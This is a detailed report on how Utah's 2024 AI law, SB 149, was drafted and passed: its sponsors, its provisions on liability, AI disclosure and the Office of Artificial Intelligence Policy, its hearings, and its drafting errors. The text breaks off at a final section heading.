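# How Kirk Cullimore drafted and passed Utah SB 149, the 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act

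## From study topic to draft bill, May 2023 to January 2024

Senate Bill 149 (SB 149) is a 2024 Utah law on how businesses use generative artificial intelligence, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or speech on request. A business cannot blame its AI when the AI deceives a customer, and some businesses and licensed professionals must disclose that a customer is dealing with AI. The law also created a state office that studies the technology and can offer companies temporary relief from rules while they test it. Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill on 13 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted it among the first state AI bills that year to go beyond government's own use of AI and cover private companies. Its official title is "Artificial Intelligence Amendments". Many people call the whole law the Artificial Intelligence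 Policy Act, but that is strictly the name of the new chapter of the commerce code that created the office.

### The people and the procedure

The sponsor, Senator Kirk Cullimore, is a Republican from Sandy, a suburb of Salt Lake City. In 2023 he was a practising lawyer and the Senate's assistant majority whip, and he has since become majority leader. His biography on the *Pro-Human AI Task Force* page of the Pro-Human AI Initiative, a later state AI programme, lists his legal work as business consulting, property, land use and technology, and credits him with laws on blockchain, digital assets and data privacy.

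Representative Jefferson Moss, a Republican from Saratoga Springs, carried the bill in the House. He was House majority whip in 2023, and outside the legislature he ran the Innovation District, a development project meant to bring research and new companies together. In an interview with the broadcaster KSL, *Will AI be bigger than the internet?*, he said that AI could have a larger impact than the internet.

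Margaret Woolley Busse had run the Department of Commerce, which licenses occupations and protects consumers, since Cox appointed her in January 2021. Before that she had worked at the US Treasury and as a strategy consultant. She came to AI through social media regulation. Utah had just passed a law regulating minors' use of the platforms, and her department had to enforce it.

Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, from about mid-January to early March. Busse said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Policy* (2025), a webinar for state and local officials, that its part-time members have full-time jobs elsewhere and little staff. They also have many bills to read. Sunny Washington, who once headed the political action committee of Utah's technology industry, said in FOX 13 News' *Lawmakers have eye on keeping artificial intelligence in check in Utah* that there were over a thousand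 the previous year.

Much of the preparation therefore happens between sessions. Interim committees of senators and representatives work through a list of study topics with help from analysts and attorneys in the legislature's research office. A committee that wants a law opens a "committee bill file", and staff prepare a draft for the committee to approve before the session. An individual legislator can also sponsor a bill without going through an interim committee. In both cases a staff attorney, called the drafting attorney, puts the idea into statutory language. During the session the bill goes through a standing committee hearing and three readings in one chamber and then the other, before going to the governor.

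### A study item and a work group

On 17 May 2023, the Business and Labor Interim Committee added artificial intelligence to its proposed study list for the year, along with alcohol, licensure by endorsement and workers' compensation. The Utah Legislature's *Interim Highlights* (2023) for that month reports that the committee also authorised its chairs, Representative Cory Maloy and Senator Curtis Bramble, to open a bill file on any topic on the list, so an AI bill could have come from the committee.

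The Business and Labor committee does not appear to have taken up AI. The Utah Legislature's June *Interim Highlights* (2023) reports that the committee heard about liquor licences, consumer complaints, lenders and massage therapists. The Government Operations committee did discuss AI that month, when the state's technology division talked about policies for state agencies. In mid-November, when interim committees were settling their bills for the coming session, Business and Labor approved eleven drafts and discussed three more. None of the fourteen listed in the Utah Legislature's November *Interim Highlights* (2023) was about AI.

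The work that led to SB 149 seems to have taken place in a less formal body, and accounts differ on when that body began. TechBuzz News (2024), reporting a year later on the launch of the new AI office, wrote that Cullimore and Moss assembled an "AI task force" in June 2023, made up of legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academic researchers and executive branch officials, including Busse. But FOX 13 News' *Utah starts crafting policies to regulate artificial intelligence*, which covered a public discussion on Friday 2 June, mentions a legislative work group on AI that the station had already reported on "earlier this week". The group therefore started no later than 1 June, and more probably in May.

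The two dates are consistent if legislators started a small group in late May and brought in outsiders in June. TechBuzz News may also have rounded the date. Neither outlet explicitly links the "work group" of 2023 to the "task force" of 2024, but Cullimore and Moss represented both publicly and the subject is the same, so it is reasonable to treat them as one effort.

Its early agenda was broad. In the first FOX 13 report, Cullimore asked whether Utah needed criminal laws on deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people) and on publishing material that AI alone had made. Moss talked about civil liberties, privacy and data. Lawmakers told the station to expect some bills that would expand useful applications of AI and others that would criminalize some uses.

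### The panel of 2 June 2023

The fullest record of what the bill's future sponsors were thinking comes from that Friday's discussion, "Navigating AI Policy in Utah: Opportunities and Risks". The Utah Policy Innovation Lab hosted it, the legislature co-sponsored it, and Moss moderated. According to TechBuzz News, the panel included Cullimore, Busse, state chief information officer Alan Fuller, state chief privacy officer Chris Bramwell, a Weber State University professor, and the heads of three AI and technology companies. One of those company heads, Barclay Burns of GenerativeImpact.AI, testified on the bill the following winter.

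Cullimore was considering two areas of law, privacy and disinformation, but made clear he was not yet making official recommendations. The most detailed account is Bridger Beal-Cvetko's article for KSL, *Utah lawmakers, tech leaders discuss potential regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023). On privacy, Cullimore described a small start-up whose model contains the data of hundreds of thousands of people, and asked how the law should deal with it. He said Utah had privacy statutes but no comprehensive way of applying them to AI, and that "we don't have the whole strategy yet".

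It is slightly unclear how much of the privacy argument was Cullimore's own. Beal-Cvetko reports him warning that companies may keep what users type into an AI system, and saying that Utah should find the right guardrails without stopping the industry from growing. TechBuzz News attributes very similar words to Bramwell. One of the reporters presumably named the wrong speaker. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to infer who designed the bill from a single quotation.

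The reports agree more on disinformation. Cullimore told FOX 13 that he wanted the public to be able to tell AI-generated content from authentic content. At the panel he went further, suggesting that the state should set the terms for verifying where a piece of information came from and whether an AI had made it, perhaps with a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. Fuller illustrated the concern with a hypothetical fabricated picture of a state legislator in the middle of a drug deal.

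Cullimore also thought that a state should act, although he accepted that privacy rules would probably have to come from the federal government or from international agreement. He argued that Utah could set a model for others to adopt because it had a consumer privacy law, technical expertise and many entrepreneurs. Utah had recently been the first state to pass major social media regulation, and he was proposing that it take a similar lead on AI.

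Busse was more interested in how governments regulate than in any particular rule. She said people used to tell her that good regulation was "reasonable and reliable", and that she had come to think relevance mattered most. Legislators pass a law and consider the matter closed, and then the thing they regulated changes. Her remedy was agility, which she admitted government is not known for. When the new office opened in July 2024, Cox pointed out that the problem is worse for a legislature that sits for 45 days a year than for most.

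Two other contributions relate to what later went into the bill. Nick Pelikan, who ran a company called Piste.AI, described chatbots so personal that a customer could not tell whether a human or a machine was answering, which he meant as a selling point. Cullimore remarked that synthetic data, artificial data that imitates the patterns of real records and can stand in for them, could have implications for policy. Burns then gave examples of its use with cancer patients and in schools.

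### From three goals to a filed bill

The task force talked to AI experts in Utah and abroad and reduced what it heard to three goals, which TechBuzz News gives as "Foster Innovation", "Protect Citizens" and "Observe and Learn". Busse has since repeated them with small changes of wording, and in KSL NewsRadio's *‘Trust in technology’* (2024) she placed them at the start of the state's conversations about AI policy. These accounts all date from after the bill passed, when its backers had reason to present it as the product of an orderly plan. The earliest record of the goals from before then is a set of slides for a Senate committee in February, the Utah Legislature's *Utah’s Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It lists the objectives as attracting innovative companies, protecting consumers from harm, and coping with an industry that changes quickly, since "We can't regulate what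 we don't understand". The three ideas were therefore in place by the time legislators debated the bill, but the only evidence that they guided the drafting from the summer of 2023 onward is the participants' memory.

Busse also said in the 2025 webinar that, while the state was working out its ideas, Utah's own AI companies told officials they needed the public to trust them, which almost surprised her. This helps explain why the first two goals did not conflict more. A company that worries about customers' distrust may want some rules, as long as its competitors have to follow them too.

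The bill became public on 25 January 2024, in the second week of the session. It was narrower and more practical than the ideas discussed the previous June. Cullimore had wanted people to be able to recognise AI, and the bill required businesses to disclose its use to customers, which fits the chatbot Pelikan had described. The bill left out his more ambitious idea, a state framework for verifying the origin of any content. A disclosure rule for businesses and professionals does nothing about an anonymous fake photograph of the kind that worried Fuller.

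The bill's treatment of privacy was similarly narrow. It set no general rule for the start-up with a model full of personal data, but added a provision on synthetic data to the definitions in the state's consumer privacy law. The interest in criminal law led to one new section in the criminal code, on crimes that a person commits with the help of generative AI. The bill most closely matches Busse's case for agility, through the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its learning laboratory, a programme that studies uses of AI with companies and experts and then recommends laws.

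Utah already had regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out new products for a limited time while regulators relax certain rules and watch what happens. The state created one for financial technology in 2019 and a general one, open to other industries, in 2021. Jacey Skinner, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, told IAPP that the learning laboratory resembled the financial sandbox in purpose and function. She said companies had been slow to use that sandbox at first, but it had since played a major part in shaping the state's regulations.

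One of the eleven drafts that the Business and Labor committee approved in November 2023 revised the general sandbox programme and the duties of the office that runs it. Busse has since called SB 149's scheme of temporary relief "our regulatory sandbox". Her department had another precedent in the Office of Professional Licensure Review, which she had helped to create. That office studies licensing rules and suggests changes to them, and its first review led to a new law on the behavioural health workforce. The people behind SB 149 therefore probably had these programmes in mind, but this is not evidence that anyone copied their text, and there is no such claim in any account of the drafting.

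### Who wrote it

The Utah Legislature's status page for the bill, *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), lists Cullimore as sponsor, Moss as House floor sponsor and Scott Elder as drafting attorney. The filed text, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149* (2024), names Elder as the person who approved it for filing. Elder was not among the attorneys assigned to the Business and Labor Interim Committee in its May, June or November records. This is consistent with the bill having come to him from Cullimore rather than the committee, though the drafting office may have assigned him the work for other reasons.

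A drafting attorney writes to a legislator's instructions, so Elder's name doesn't show where the ideas came from. Later accounts differ on whom they credit. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses* (2025) called Cullimore the lead lawmaker behind the bill. The Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative*, a state web page, says Cullimore and Moss led the effort. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills to conservative state legislators, wrote in 2024 that the two had "spearheaded" it.

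Utah Business (2024) used the same verb for Busse. Its profile says she spearheaded the state's efforts "to draft and implement" the new rules, including both the consumer protection provisions and the AI office, and quotes her as saying she was handed the subject when she had no spare capacity. This is the strongest statement of her department's part in the drafting, but the magazine was honouring her as one of the state's most influential women, so the writer had little reason to divide the credit. In *Utah aims to be at forefront of AI technology*, Par Kermani of KSL made the more modest claim that Busse helped to build the framework around the bill.

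In *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, Cox and Busse (2025) extend the credit to leaders in industry, academia and government. Companies may also have influenced the wording. Busse said in the webinar that large technology firms keep lobbyists in Utah and that the state has often adjusted the language of its technology bills after hearing from them, but she did not say whether SB 149 was one of them.

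None of these accounts connects a person with a provision, and how Cullimore, Moss, the task force, the Department of Commerce and Elder divided the work remains undocumented. Busse and a policy adviser, Greg Whisenant, presented the bill with Cullimore at the hearings. Before the House committee on 20 February 2024, Busse explained how the learning laboratory would work, while Cullimore spoke of government's "light touch". This is weak evidence of who wrote that part, since Busse's department was going to run the laboratory and she would have had good reason to explain it whoever had written it.

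## What the bill said when it was filed on 25 January 2024

The filed bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), is twenty pages long. About half the pages reprint existing law to show where a few small insertions go. The new material is a section on consumer protection, a short section in the criminal code, and a chapter that sets up the AI office and its laboratory.

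### Generative AI is no excuse

The consumer protection section applies to generative AI, which the bill defines as a system that "is trained on data", interacts with a person through text, sound or images, and produces "non-scripted outputs similar to outputs created by a human" with little or no human oversight. A recorded phone menu falls outside this definition because someone scripted every line. A program that scores loan applications in the background probably does too, because it doesn't interact with the applicant.

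*How the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* (McDermott Will & Emery, 2024) describes the bill's definition of generative AI as vague enough to cover almost any system built with machine learning. This slightly overstates the definition's reach, because the system must also communicate with someone. But the comparison with human output does exclude very little, since people produce everything from text messages to charts. The phrase about oversight is also awkward. If an employee reads each AI draft before sending it, the business could argue that its system isn't generative AI under the bill.

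Under the bill's central rule, a business that breaks a law enforced by the Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement, carried out the offending act or helped with it. The division enforced 26 acts at the time, according to its governing statute as published in Justia's *Consumer protection division established* (2023). The most general is the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act, which prohibits deceptive selling. Others cover telephone solicitation, charity appeals, ticket sales, pawnshops, health spas, online dating and consumer privacy.

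The rule stops a business from using its AI tool as an excuse, but it doesn't make anything deceptive that was honest before. Byte Back (2024), a legal blog, summed up the effect by saying that a business must answer for the AI tool it chooses to use. In the sponsors' example, from slides shown to the Senate committee in February, a firm pays an AI consultancy to produce advertisements on the fly, and one of them illegally includes a celebrity's likeness. The consultancy may not defend itself by blaming the software. Judging by their titles, none of the 26 acts is about likenesses, so the example works best if the advertisement also breaks the sales practices law, for instance by falsely implying that the celebrity has approved the product.

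The filed bill had no rule for deciding when a business knows what its AI is telling people. This matters because many of the deceptive acts listed in the sales practices law count only if the supplier commits them "knowingly or intentionally". If a shop's chatbot invented a discount that nobody at the shop knew about, the shop couldn't blame the chatbot, but it might still say that it did not know.

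The bill's rule on liability for AI that violates consumer protection laws applies whether or not a business discloses the AI. The summary printed at the top of the bill makes the rule look weaker by adding the condition "if not properly disclosed", which suggests that a business could deceive customers once it had told them they were talking to a machine.

The criminal section extends the idea to offences in general. It lets a court find a person guilty of committing an offence with the aid of generative AI, or of intentionally prompting or otherwise causing the AI to commit one. The first part probably adds little, since someone who commits fraud with a chatbot's help has already committed fraud. The second is more useful to a prosecutor because it blocks the argument that the software committed the offence and the defendant only prompted it.

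The Utah Legislature's February slides describe this section as requiring the AI to have been under the person's direct or indirect control or influence at the time, but the filed text has no such condition. The slides also list bans on distributing counterfeit intimate images and on using AI to exploit minors sexually, neither of which is in SB 149. MultiState's *Utah AI Policy Overview* (2024) notes that SB 149 was one of a package of AI bills Utah enacted that year, and the slides seem to have covered more than one of them.

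### Two disclosure duties

The bill required most businesses to disclose their AI only if a customer asked or otherwise prompted them to. They then had to disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that the person was interacting with AI and not a human. This general duty applied to anyone who used generative AI to interact with a person in connection with one of the division's 26 acts. Snell & Wilmer's *Utah Passes Artificial Intelligence Legislation* gives telemarketing and charitable solicitations as examples.

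In the sponsors' example, someone receives a text message from REI, an outdoor equipment retailer, offering financing, and cannot tell whether a person or an AI is writing. The AI must answer honestly if the customer asks, but the retailer has no duty to disclose the AI otherwise. The bill does not specify how the answer must be worded, but McDermott Will & Emery's lawyers thought that a line in the terms and conditions would probably not be conspicuous enough, so a company would have to train its AI to say that it is an AI.

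People in regulated occupations, which require a licence or state certification from the Department of Commerce, had a stricter duty. They had to disclose the use of AI prominently even if nobody asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or by electronic message before a written exchange. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) mentions accounting, architecture, engineering, nursing, pharmacy and genetic counselling as regulated occupations, and National Law Review's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024) adds medicine, dentistry and clinical mental health.

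The sponsors imagined a licensed mental health company using AI in a public school to talk to potential clients. The company would have to tell them clearly that they were dealing with a machine. The example is persuasive, but it may go further than the text, which applies to AI used "in the provision of regulated services", because talking to a potential client may not yet be a service. McDermott Will & Emery raised the same problem with care coordination and record management, where it is often hard to tell when the practice of medicine begins and ends. The firm also found it unclear whether a professional had to repeat the disclosure at each use and whether the duty extended to unlicensed colleagues acting on the professional's behalf.

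Under the bill, nobody could provide a regulated service through generative AI without meeting the occupation's ordinary requirements, so a company could not offer AI therapy without a licence simply by labelling it as AI.

Which of the two duties applies depends on who is using the AI, and McDermott Will & Emery gave an example of the odd results this could produce. A company that uses AI to help patients decide what care they need has to disclose it only on request, but a physician who uses a similar tool to discuss a patient's symptoms has to disclose it at the outset. The patient may need the warning equally in both cases. The sponsors argued in the slides that people should know when they are dealing with a machine in "sensitive interactions", and a professional licence was a convenient but rough way to identify those interactions.

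Under SB 149, a shop's chatbot never had to disclose that it was AI unless a customer asked. Later accounts sometimes merge this duty with the separate duty to disclose up front. The Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*, reporting on the 2025 bill that narrowed the rules, incorrectly describes the original law as requiring up-front disclosure for all AI-powered chatbots.

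### Fines

The division's director could fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation of the consumer protection section. The division could also go to court, where a judge could order the business to stop, fine it up to $2,500 per violation, and make it pay any money it had received through the violation to the people it had harmed. If the division won, the court had to award it legal fees, court costs and the cost of investigating.

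Anyone who disobeyed an administrative or court order faced a separate penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, which the attorney general could seek on the division's behalf. McDermott Will & Emery's briefing wrongly applies the $5,000 figure to any failure to disclose. A first failure carried an administrative fine of at most $2,500.

The bill does not define what counts as a single violation. If each exchange counts as one, the director can fine a dental practice up to $50,000 (20 × $2,500) when its AI assistant starts 20 written exchanges with patients without disclosing that it is AI. If the director also orders the practice to comply and it ignores the order in three more exchanges, it risks another $15,000 (3 × $5,000), for a total of $65,000.

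Legislative analysts expected much smaller amounts. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note S.B. 149* (2024), an official estimate of the bill's cost dated 30 January, assumes that around 70 companies might each pay an $800 fine, for a total of $56,000. It also includes about $133,000 over two budget years for the attorney general's office to handle extra cases. The note attributes the fines to breaches of the new AI office's regulations, but the filed text gives the division the power to impose fines, and only for breaches of the consumer protection section.

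### Two changes to existing law

Utah bills underline new language, but plain-text copies lose the underlining. In a plain-text copy of SB 149, all of section 13-11-4, the list of deceptive acts in the sales practices law, might look new. The list takes up more than four pages of the bill, and its subjects include fake closing-down sales, pyramid schemes and gift certificates.

The version of SB 149 filed in January added "license, certification," to an item on false credentials, which already prohibited a supplier from knowingly claiming a sponsorship, approval or affiliation it did not have. Those words are the only insertion in that section in the official marked-up text of the final bill (Utah Legislature, 2024). The item does not mention AI and applies equally to a person who lies about a licence, but it fits the bill's concern with professional services. A company that deliberately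 presented its chatbot as a licensed therapist would be committing a deceptive act even if nobody asked whether the therapist was human.

The second change concerns synthetic data, which Cullimore had raised at the panel the previous June. It amends the *Utah Consumer Privacy Act*, which he had sponsored in 2022. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Rice (2023), people's rights under that act include having a company delete their personal data, obtaining the data in a portable form, and opting out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. A company must act on a request within 45 days.

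None of this applies to data that the act doesn't count as personal. The act already excluded "deidentified" data, which cannot reasonably be linked to an individual, and SB 149 added one line stating that deidentified data includes synthetic data. Orrick's *Utah AI Laws Require Consumer-Facing Disclosures Starting May 1* (2024) summarises the change as excluding synthetic data from personal data. A hospital supplier that tests software on artificial patient records would not have to search them when a real patient asks it to delete her data.

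To treat ordinary data as deidentified, a company must take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from linking it to a person, publicly promise not to reidentify it, and bind recipients by contract to the same conditions. The new line counts synthetic data as deidentified without repeating these conditions, so companies may also benefit by arguing that synthetic data doesn't have to meet them.

The definition of synthetic data limits the exclusion to data that comes from computer algorithms or statistical models and contains no personal data. Generative models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and an artificial record that repeated a real patient's details would not meet the definition. A company would therefore have to check its output before relying on the exclusion.

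### The office and the learning laboratory

The bill created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the Department of Commerce, with a director appointed by the department's executive director, then Busse. IAPP's *Utah brings gen AI into consumer protection realm with bill passage* places the office within the department's consumer protection division, which is a common mistake. The division punishes violations, while the office studies AI and can arrange lighter penalties for a company.

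The office's work was also meant to cover more than generative AI. For this chapter, the bill defines artificial intelligence more broadly, as a machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments. The laboratory could therefore still study the loan-scoring program, which the disclosure rules probably don't cover.

The office had to run the learning laboratory, consult businesses and others about possible regulation, and write the laboratory's rules on matters such as fees, data use and cybersecurity. It also had to report before 30 November each year to the Business and Labor Interim Committee, which had put AI on its study list in 2023. The report was to cover the laboratory's planned studies, its findings and recommended laws. The bill appropriated no money, but fiscal analysts estimated that the office's staff and equipment would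 cost about $1.1 million over the first two budget years.

The laboratory starts from a "learning agenda", a list of AI policy questions the office chooses to study. The slides list consumer protection, data privacy, health care and education as possible subjects. The office then seeks companies with relevant technology and expertise, by invitation or application. Each approved company signs a participation agreement with the office and the relevant state agencies. The analysts expected each participating company to pay a $2,500 fee.

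Joining the laboratory does not by itself relax any rule. For that, a participant has to apply separately for a regulatory mitigation agreement and satisfy the office on five points:

1. It has the technical expertise to develop and test the technology responsibly.
2. It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
3. The technology offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers, which may outweigh the risks of softer enforcement.
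4. It has an effective plan for monitoring and minimising those risks.
5. It has limited the scale, scope and duration of the test in line with a risk assessment.

The third test is fairly easy to pass as written, because it requires only potential benefits that "may" outweigh the risks. Much therefore depends on the judgement of the office, which may consult other agencies and outside experts before deciding.

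If the office agrees, it and the relevant agencies sign an agreement with the company. The agreement must limit the use of the technology, including how many and what kinds of users it may have and where it may be used. It must also list the safeguards and specify the relief the company receives. This can include smaller fines, time to fix a problem before any penalty applies, and special terms on when the company must compensate users. The bill also allows "other terms" suited to the technology, and the slides mention limited exemptions from the law. IAPP reports that Busse told the House hearing that a developer whose product deceived a customer could work with regulators to reduce the penalty and make the customer whole. She said this would encourage small developers to innovate without fear.

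A participant remains subject to every requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or change. McDermott Will & Emery therefore went too far when it told clients that participants could test products "without compliance concerns". A participant must also keep records and immediately report any incident that harms consumers, breaches privacy or involves unauthorised use of data. The office can remove a participant at any time and for any reason, and the state accepts no liability for what happens during the test.

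An agreement could last up to 12 months. A participant could request one 12-month extension but had to do so at least 30 days before the first period ended. The definition of a mitigation agreement cited a section of the code that did not exist, an error the Utah State Senate (2024) corrected in committee.

### The repeal date

The bill gave the AI chapter a repeal date of 1 May 2025, one year after it was to take effect. Unless legislators acted, the office, the laboratory and the mitigation agreements would lapse. The fiscal analysts therefore included no cost for the office in the budget year after the repeal date.

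The repeal date applied only to the chapter. The ban on blaming the AI, both disclosure duties, the fines, the change on synthetic data and the criminal section were outside it and had no expiry date. Calling the whole bill the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act makes this easy to miss. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes the professional disclosure duty as part of the act and says the act was due to expire, which suggests that the duty would have expired too. It also gives the date as 7 May 2025, but the date in both the filed and final texts is 1 May.

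One year was very short for the programme the chapter described. The office would have had to write its rules, recruit companies and finish its first annual report by the end of November 2024, leaving the 2025 session as the legislature's only regular chance to act on the findings or renew the office. Mitigation agreements could also have outlasted the chapter. A 12-month agreement signed on 1 August 2024 would have had three months left when the chapter lapsed, and an extension would have carried it into the summer of 2026. The filed text contains no provision for agreements still running when the chapter lapsed. The problem never arose, because legislators extended the chapter's end date in 2025.

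## Hearings, one amendment and unanimous votes, January to March 2024

SB 149 went from filing to the governor's signature in 48 days, and no legislator voted against it at any stage. The Utah Legislature's status page lists six counted votes, including one on the only amendment.

| Date | Vote | For-against-absent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Amendment, Senate Business and Labor Committee | 4-0-4 |
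| 8 February | Bill, Senate Business and Labor Committee | 6-0-2 |
| 12 February | Senate, second reading | 22-0-7 |
| 13 February | Senate, third reading | 26-0-3 |
| 20 February | House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee | 7-0-3 |
| 28 February | House, third reading | 73-0-2 |

### The Senate hearing

The Senate introduced the bill on 26 January and sent it three days later to its Business and Labor Committee, where Cullimore was a member. Curtis Bramble, who could have opened his own AI bill file the previous May, chaired the committee.

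According to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024), the 8 February meeting opened at 8:13 a.m. with four of the eight members absent, including Bramble. SB 149 was first on the agenda, and Cullimore began by moving to amend it. The filed text defined a regulatory mitigation agreement by reference to section 13-70-104, which did not exist. The amendment changed the number to 13-70-302, the section that describes the agreements. All four members present, including Cullimore, voted for the amendment.

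LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a page on a legislation-tracking site, dates the amendment to 26 January. If that is right, somebody noticed the mistake the day after filing, and two weeks passed before the correction got a hearing. The legislature's page gives only the date of the vote.

Cullimore then presented the bill with Busse and Greg Whisenant, her policy adviser, and six members of the public spoke. Five were in favour:

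- Ginger Chinn, a vice president of the Salt Lake Chamber, a business association
- David Barney, co-founder of ElizaChat, a start-up building an AI mental health service for young people
- Barclay Burns of Generative Impact, who had been on the panel of June 2023
- Bo Nemelka, a strategy partner at Intermountain Health, a hospital group
- Ryan Allenbach, co-founder of Agreed Software

The sixth, Bree Jones of Gamezer Studio, spoke "to the bill", the minutes' wording for a comment neither for nor against. The minutes record each speaker's position but not their reasons. Chinn's support carries some weight because the Chamber did not support every bill that morning. She later spoke against another one, on cost sharing.

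By the final vote, Bramble and two other members had arrived. Senator Todd Weiler, who had voted for the amendment, was counted as absent, but he was voting again by the third bill of the morning. A member counted as absent may therefore only have been out of the room during the vote. The committee's report has a time of 8:58 a.m. (Utah State Senate, 2024), so the whole item took at most 45 minutes.

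### Thirteen minutes on the Senate floor

The Utah Senate normally votes on a bill twice, after its second and third readings. On 12 February, the second reading and vote took less than five minutes. The Senate took the bill up again at 11:28 the next morning and "circled" it 33 seconds later, meaning that members agreed by voice vote to set it aside temporarily. They "uncircled" it 14 minutes later and passed it within another eight minutes. The Utah Legislature gives no reason for the pause, but such a short one is weak evidence of a dispute. It probably had a practical cause, perhaps a senator's absence from the chamber.

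SB 149 had about 13 minutes on the Senate floor, including voting time but excluding the pause. The status page lists Cullimore as the presenter on both days. The seven absences on the first day do not look like silent opposition, because votes in favour rose from 22 to 26 the next day, which means at least four of the absent senators supported the bill in the second vote.

### The House hearing

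The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee heard the bill next, on 20 February. Cullimore presented it again, this time with Busse alone. According to IAPP, he argued that the bill was deliberately less strict than others because the state did not want to get in the way of innovation. "In Utah, we believe government should have a light touch," he said.

Busse argued that the learning laboratory would let the state "be agile" in a field that was changing very fast, because it could keep looking ahead and bring recommendations to legislators. Her argument made Cullimore's easier to accept, since a legislator who worried that the bill did too little could be reassured that an office would have the job of reporting back on what else was needed.

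The fiscal analysts saw the bill a little differently from Cullimore. In their 30 January note, they had predicted a "medium increase in the regulatory burden" on residents or businesses.

The Utah Legislature's *Minutes House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024) lists seven speakers from the public, six of them in support. Barney and Burns returned. The other supporters were Nate Sanders, chief executive of a company called Artifact; John Wright and Gabby Wright, whose affiliations are not listed; and Zack Boyd, a Brigham Young University (BYU) professor who later led the office that the bill created. The seventh speaker, Joe Ross, from a non-profit that develops AI, spoke "to" the bill.

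Eleven members of the public spoke at the two hearings, two of them twice, and the minutes record nobody speaking against the bill. Five of the eleven ran companies, at least two of which worked with AI. Barney had an especially direct interest, since ElizaChat later became the first applicant for regulatory relief. The minutes record nobody speaking for consumers or patients, whom the bill's duties were meant to protect, or for the licensed professions, on which those duties fell most heavily. The testimony is good evidence that local start-ups and large employers liked the bill, but much weaker evidence of what anyone else thought.

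Seven members voted for the bill. The other three, Representatives Melissa Ballard, Paul Cutler and Ariel Defay, had probably left by then. They voted on both of the afternoon's earlier bills but missed every vote from SB 149 to the end of the meeting.

### The cost, and a week in the Rules Committee

The committee reported the bill favourably but recommended that, "due to fiscal impact", it go to the Rules Committee "for prioritization" (Utah House of Representatives, 2024). Bills that cost money compete for the same budget, so the House can hold them back and decide which ones to bring to the floor. SB 149 stayed in Rules from 21 to 27 February.

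The Utah Legislature's fiscal note estimated that the new office would cost $186,800 in the budget year already under way and $934,000 in the next. The money would come from the Commerce Service Account, which collects fees and fines and transfers some of its money to the state's General Fund each year. The bill would reduce that transfer. The analysts also expected $15,000 in fees and fines in the first year and $95,000 a year after that, which left a net cost to the state's main funds of $1,010,800 over the two years.

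The $95,000 is a rough guess that includes $56,000 in fines the analysts expected. If the remaining $39,000 was to come from the laboratory's $2,500 participation fee, they must have expected about 16 participants a year. They also counted the full $95,000 in the budget year that began in July 2025, two months after the laboratory's repeal date, when it could no longer have charged fees. This small error made the bill look slightly cheaper than it was.

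The House gave the bill its second reading at 8 p.m. on 27 February, the day it left the Rules Committee. Moss presented it the next morning, on day 43 of the 45-day session. The third reading and vote took 6 minutes and 33 seconds. The House made no changes, so the Senate did not have to vote again.

### What changed in the text

Apart from layout, the Utah Legislature's enrolled text of SB 149, the final version prepared for signature, differs from the filed text in only two ways. It has a corrected section number, and staff added the word "and" to the fifth test for a mitigation agreement, so that "scale, scope, duration" became "scale, scope, and duration".

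Several drafting errors remained in the bill. The summary at the top still has the mistaken condition about disclosure. The rule on how professionals must disclose AI is missing the "in" from "described in Subsection (4)(a)". The chapter appears in the repeal clause as the "Artificial Intelligence Act", without "Policy".

The privacy section contains a more serious mistake of the same kind that the amendment fixed. To treat data as deidentified, a company must bind anyone who receives the data to two conditions, which the old law set out in subsections (14)(b)(i) and (ii). SB 149 renumbered those subsections as (14)(a)(ii)(A) and (B) to make room for a line on synthetic data, but it left the old numbers in the sentence that refers to them. In the enrolled text, (14)(b) is the line on synthetic data and has no parts (i) and (ii). A court could easily work out what the legislature meant, but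 the mistake was in the bill from the day it was filed and remained through two committees and three floor votes.

### The companion bills

Cullimore and Busse's slides also listed bans on counterfeit intimate images and on using AI to exploit minors, and a change that would widen the term "computer generated" to include AI, none of which are in SB 149. The Senate slides had a general title, but the Utah Legislature's copy of the House slides has "SB 149" on the first slide. The presenters seem to have reused the deck in a hurry, since the House slides still carry the Senate committee's name and both sets end with "CONFIDENTIAL DRAFT".

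Johnson and Feinauer (2024), in *Deepfakes, AI, and Intimate Images*, a brief by two of the legislature's policy analysts, show where these provisions belong. Three other bills of the same session carried them:

- **SB 66**, by Senator Karen Kwan, changed the definition of a counterfeit intimate image. Deseret News reported that Kwan, a Democrat, wanted to add the word "generated" to close a possible loophole for AI. Distributing such images was already a crime.
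- **HB 148**, by Representative Defay, made clear that material prohibited under the state's Sexual Exploitation Act includes computer-generated videos. It is probably the source of the slide about the term "computer generated".
- **HB 238** widened the definition of child sexual abuse material. MultiState describes the change as bringing in artificially generated content.

Kwan sat on the Senate committee that heard SB 149 and Defay sat on the House committee, so each committee had a member who knew that the slides described other bills. Other legislators may not have known this. Anyone who relied on the slides could have thought that SB 149 also targeted deepfake pornography, which would have made the bill hard to oppose.

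Johnson and Feinauer count at least ten bills and one resolution on AI since 2020, all but two of them from 2024. SB 131, one of the bills MultiState lists, requires political advertisements to disclose synthetic media. It addresses the worry about disinformation that Cullimore raised in 2023 more directly than SB 149 does.

### Why nobody voted no

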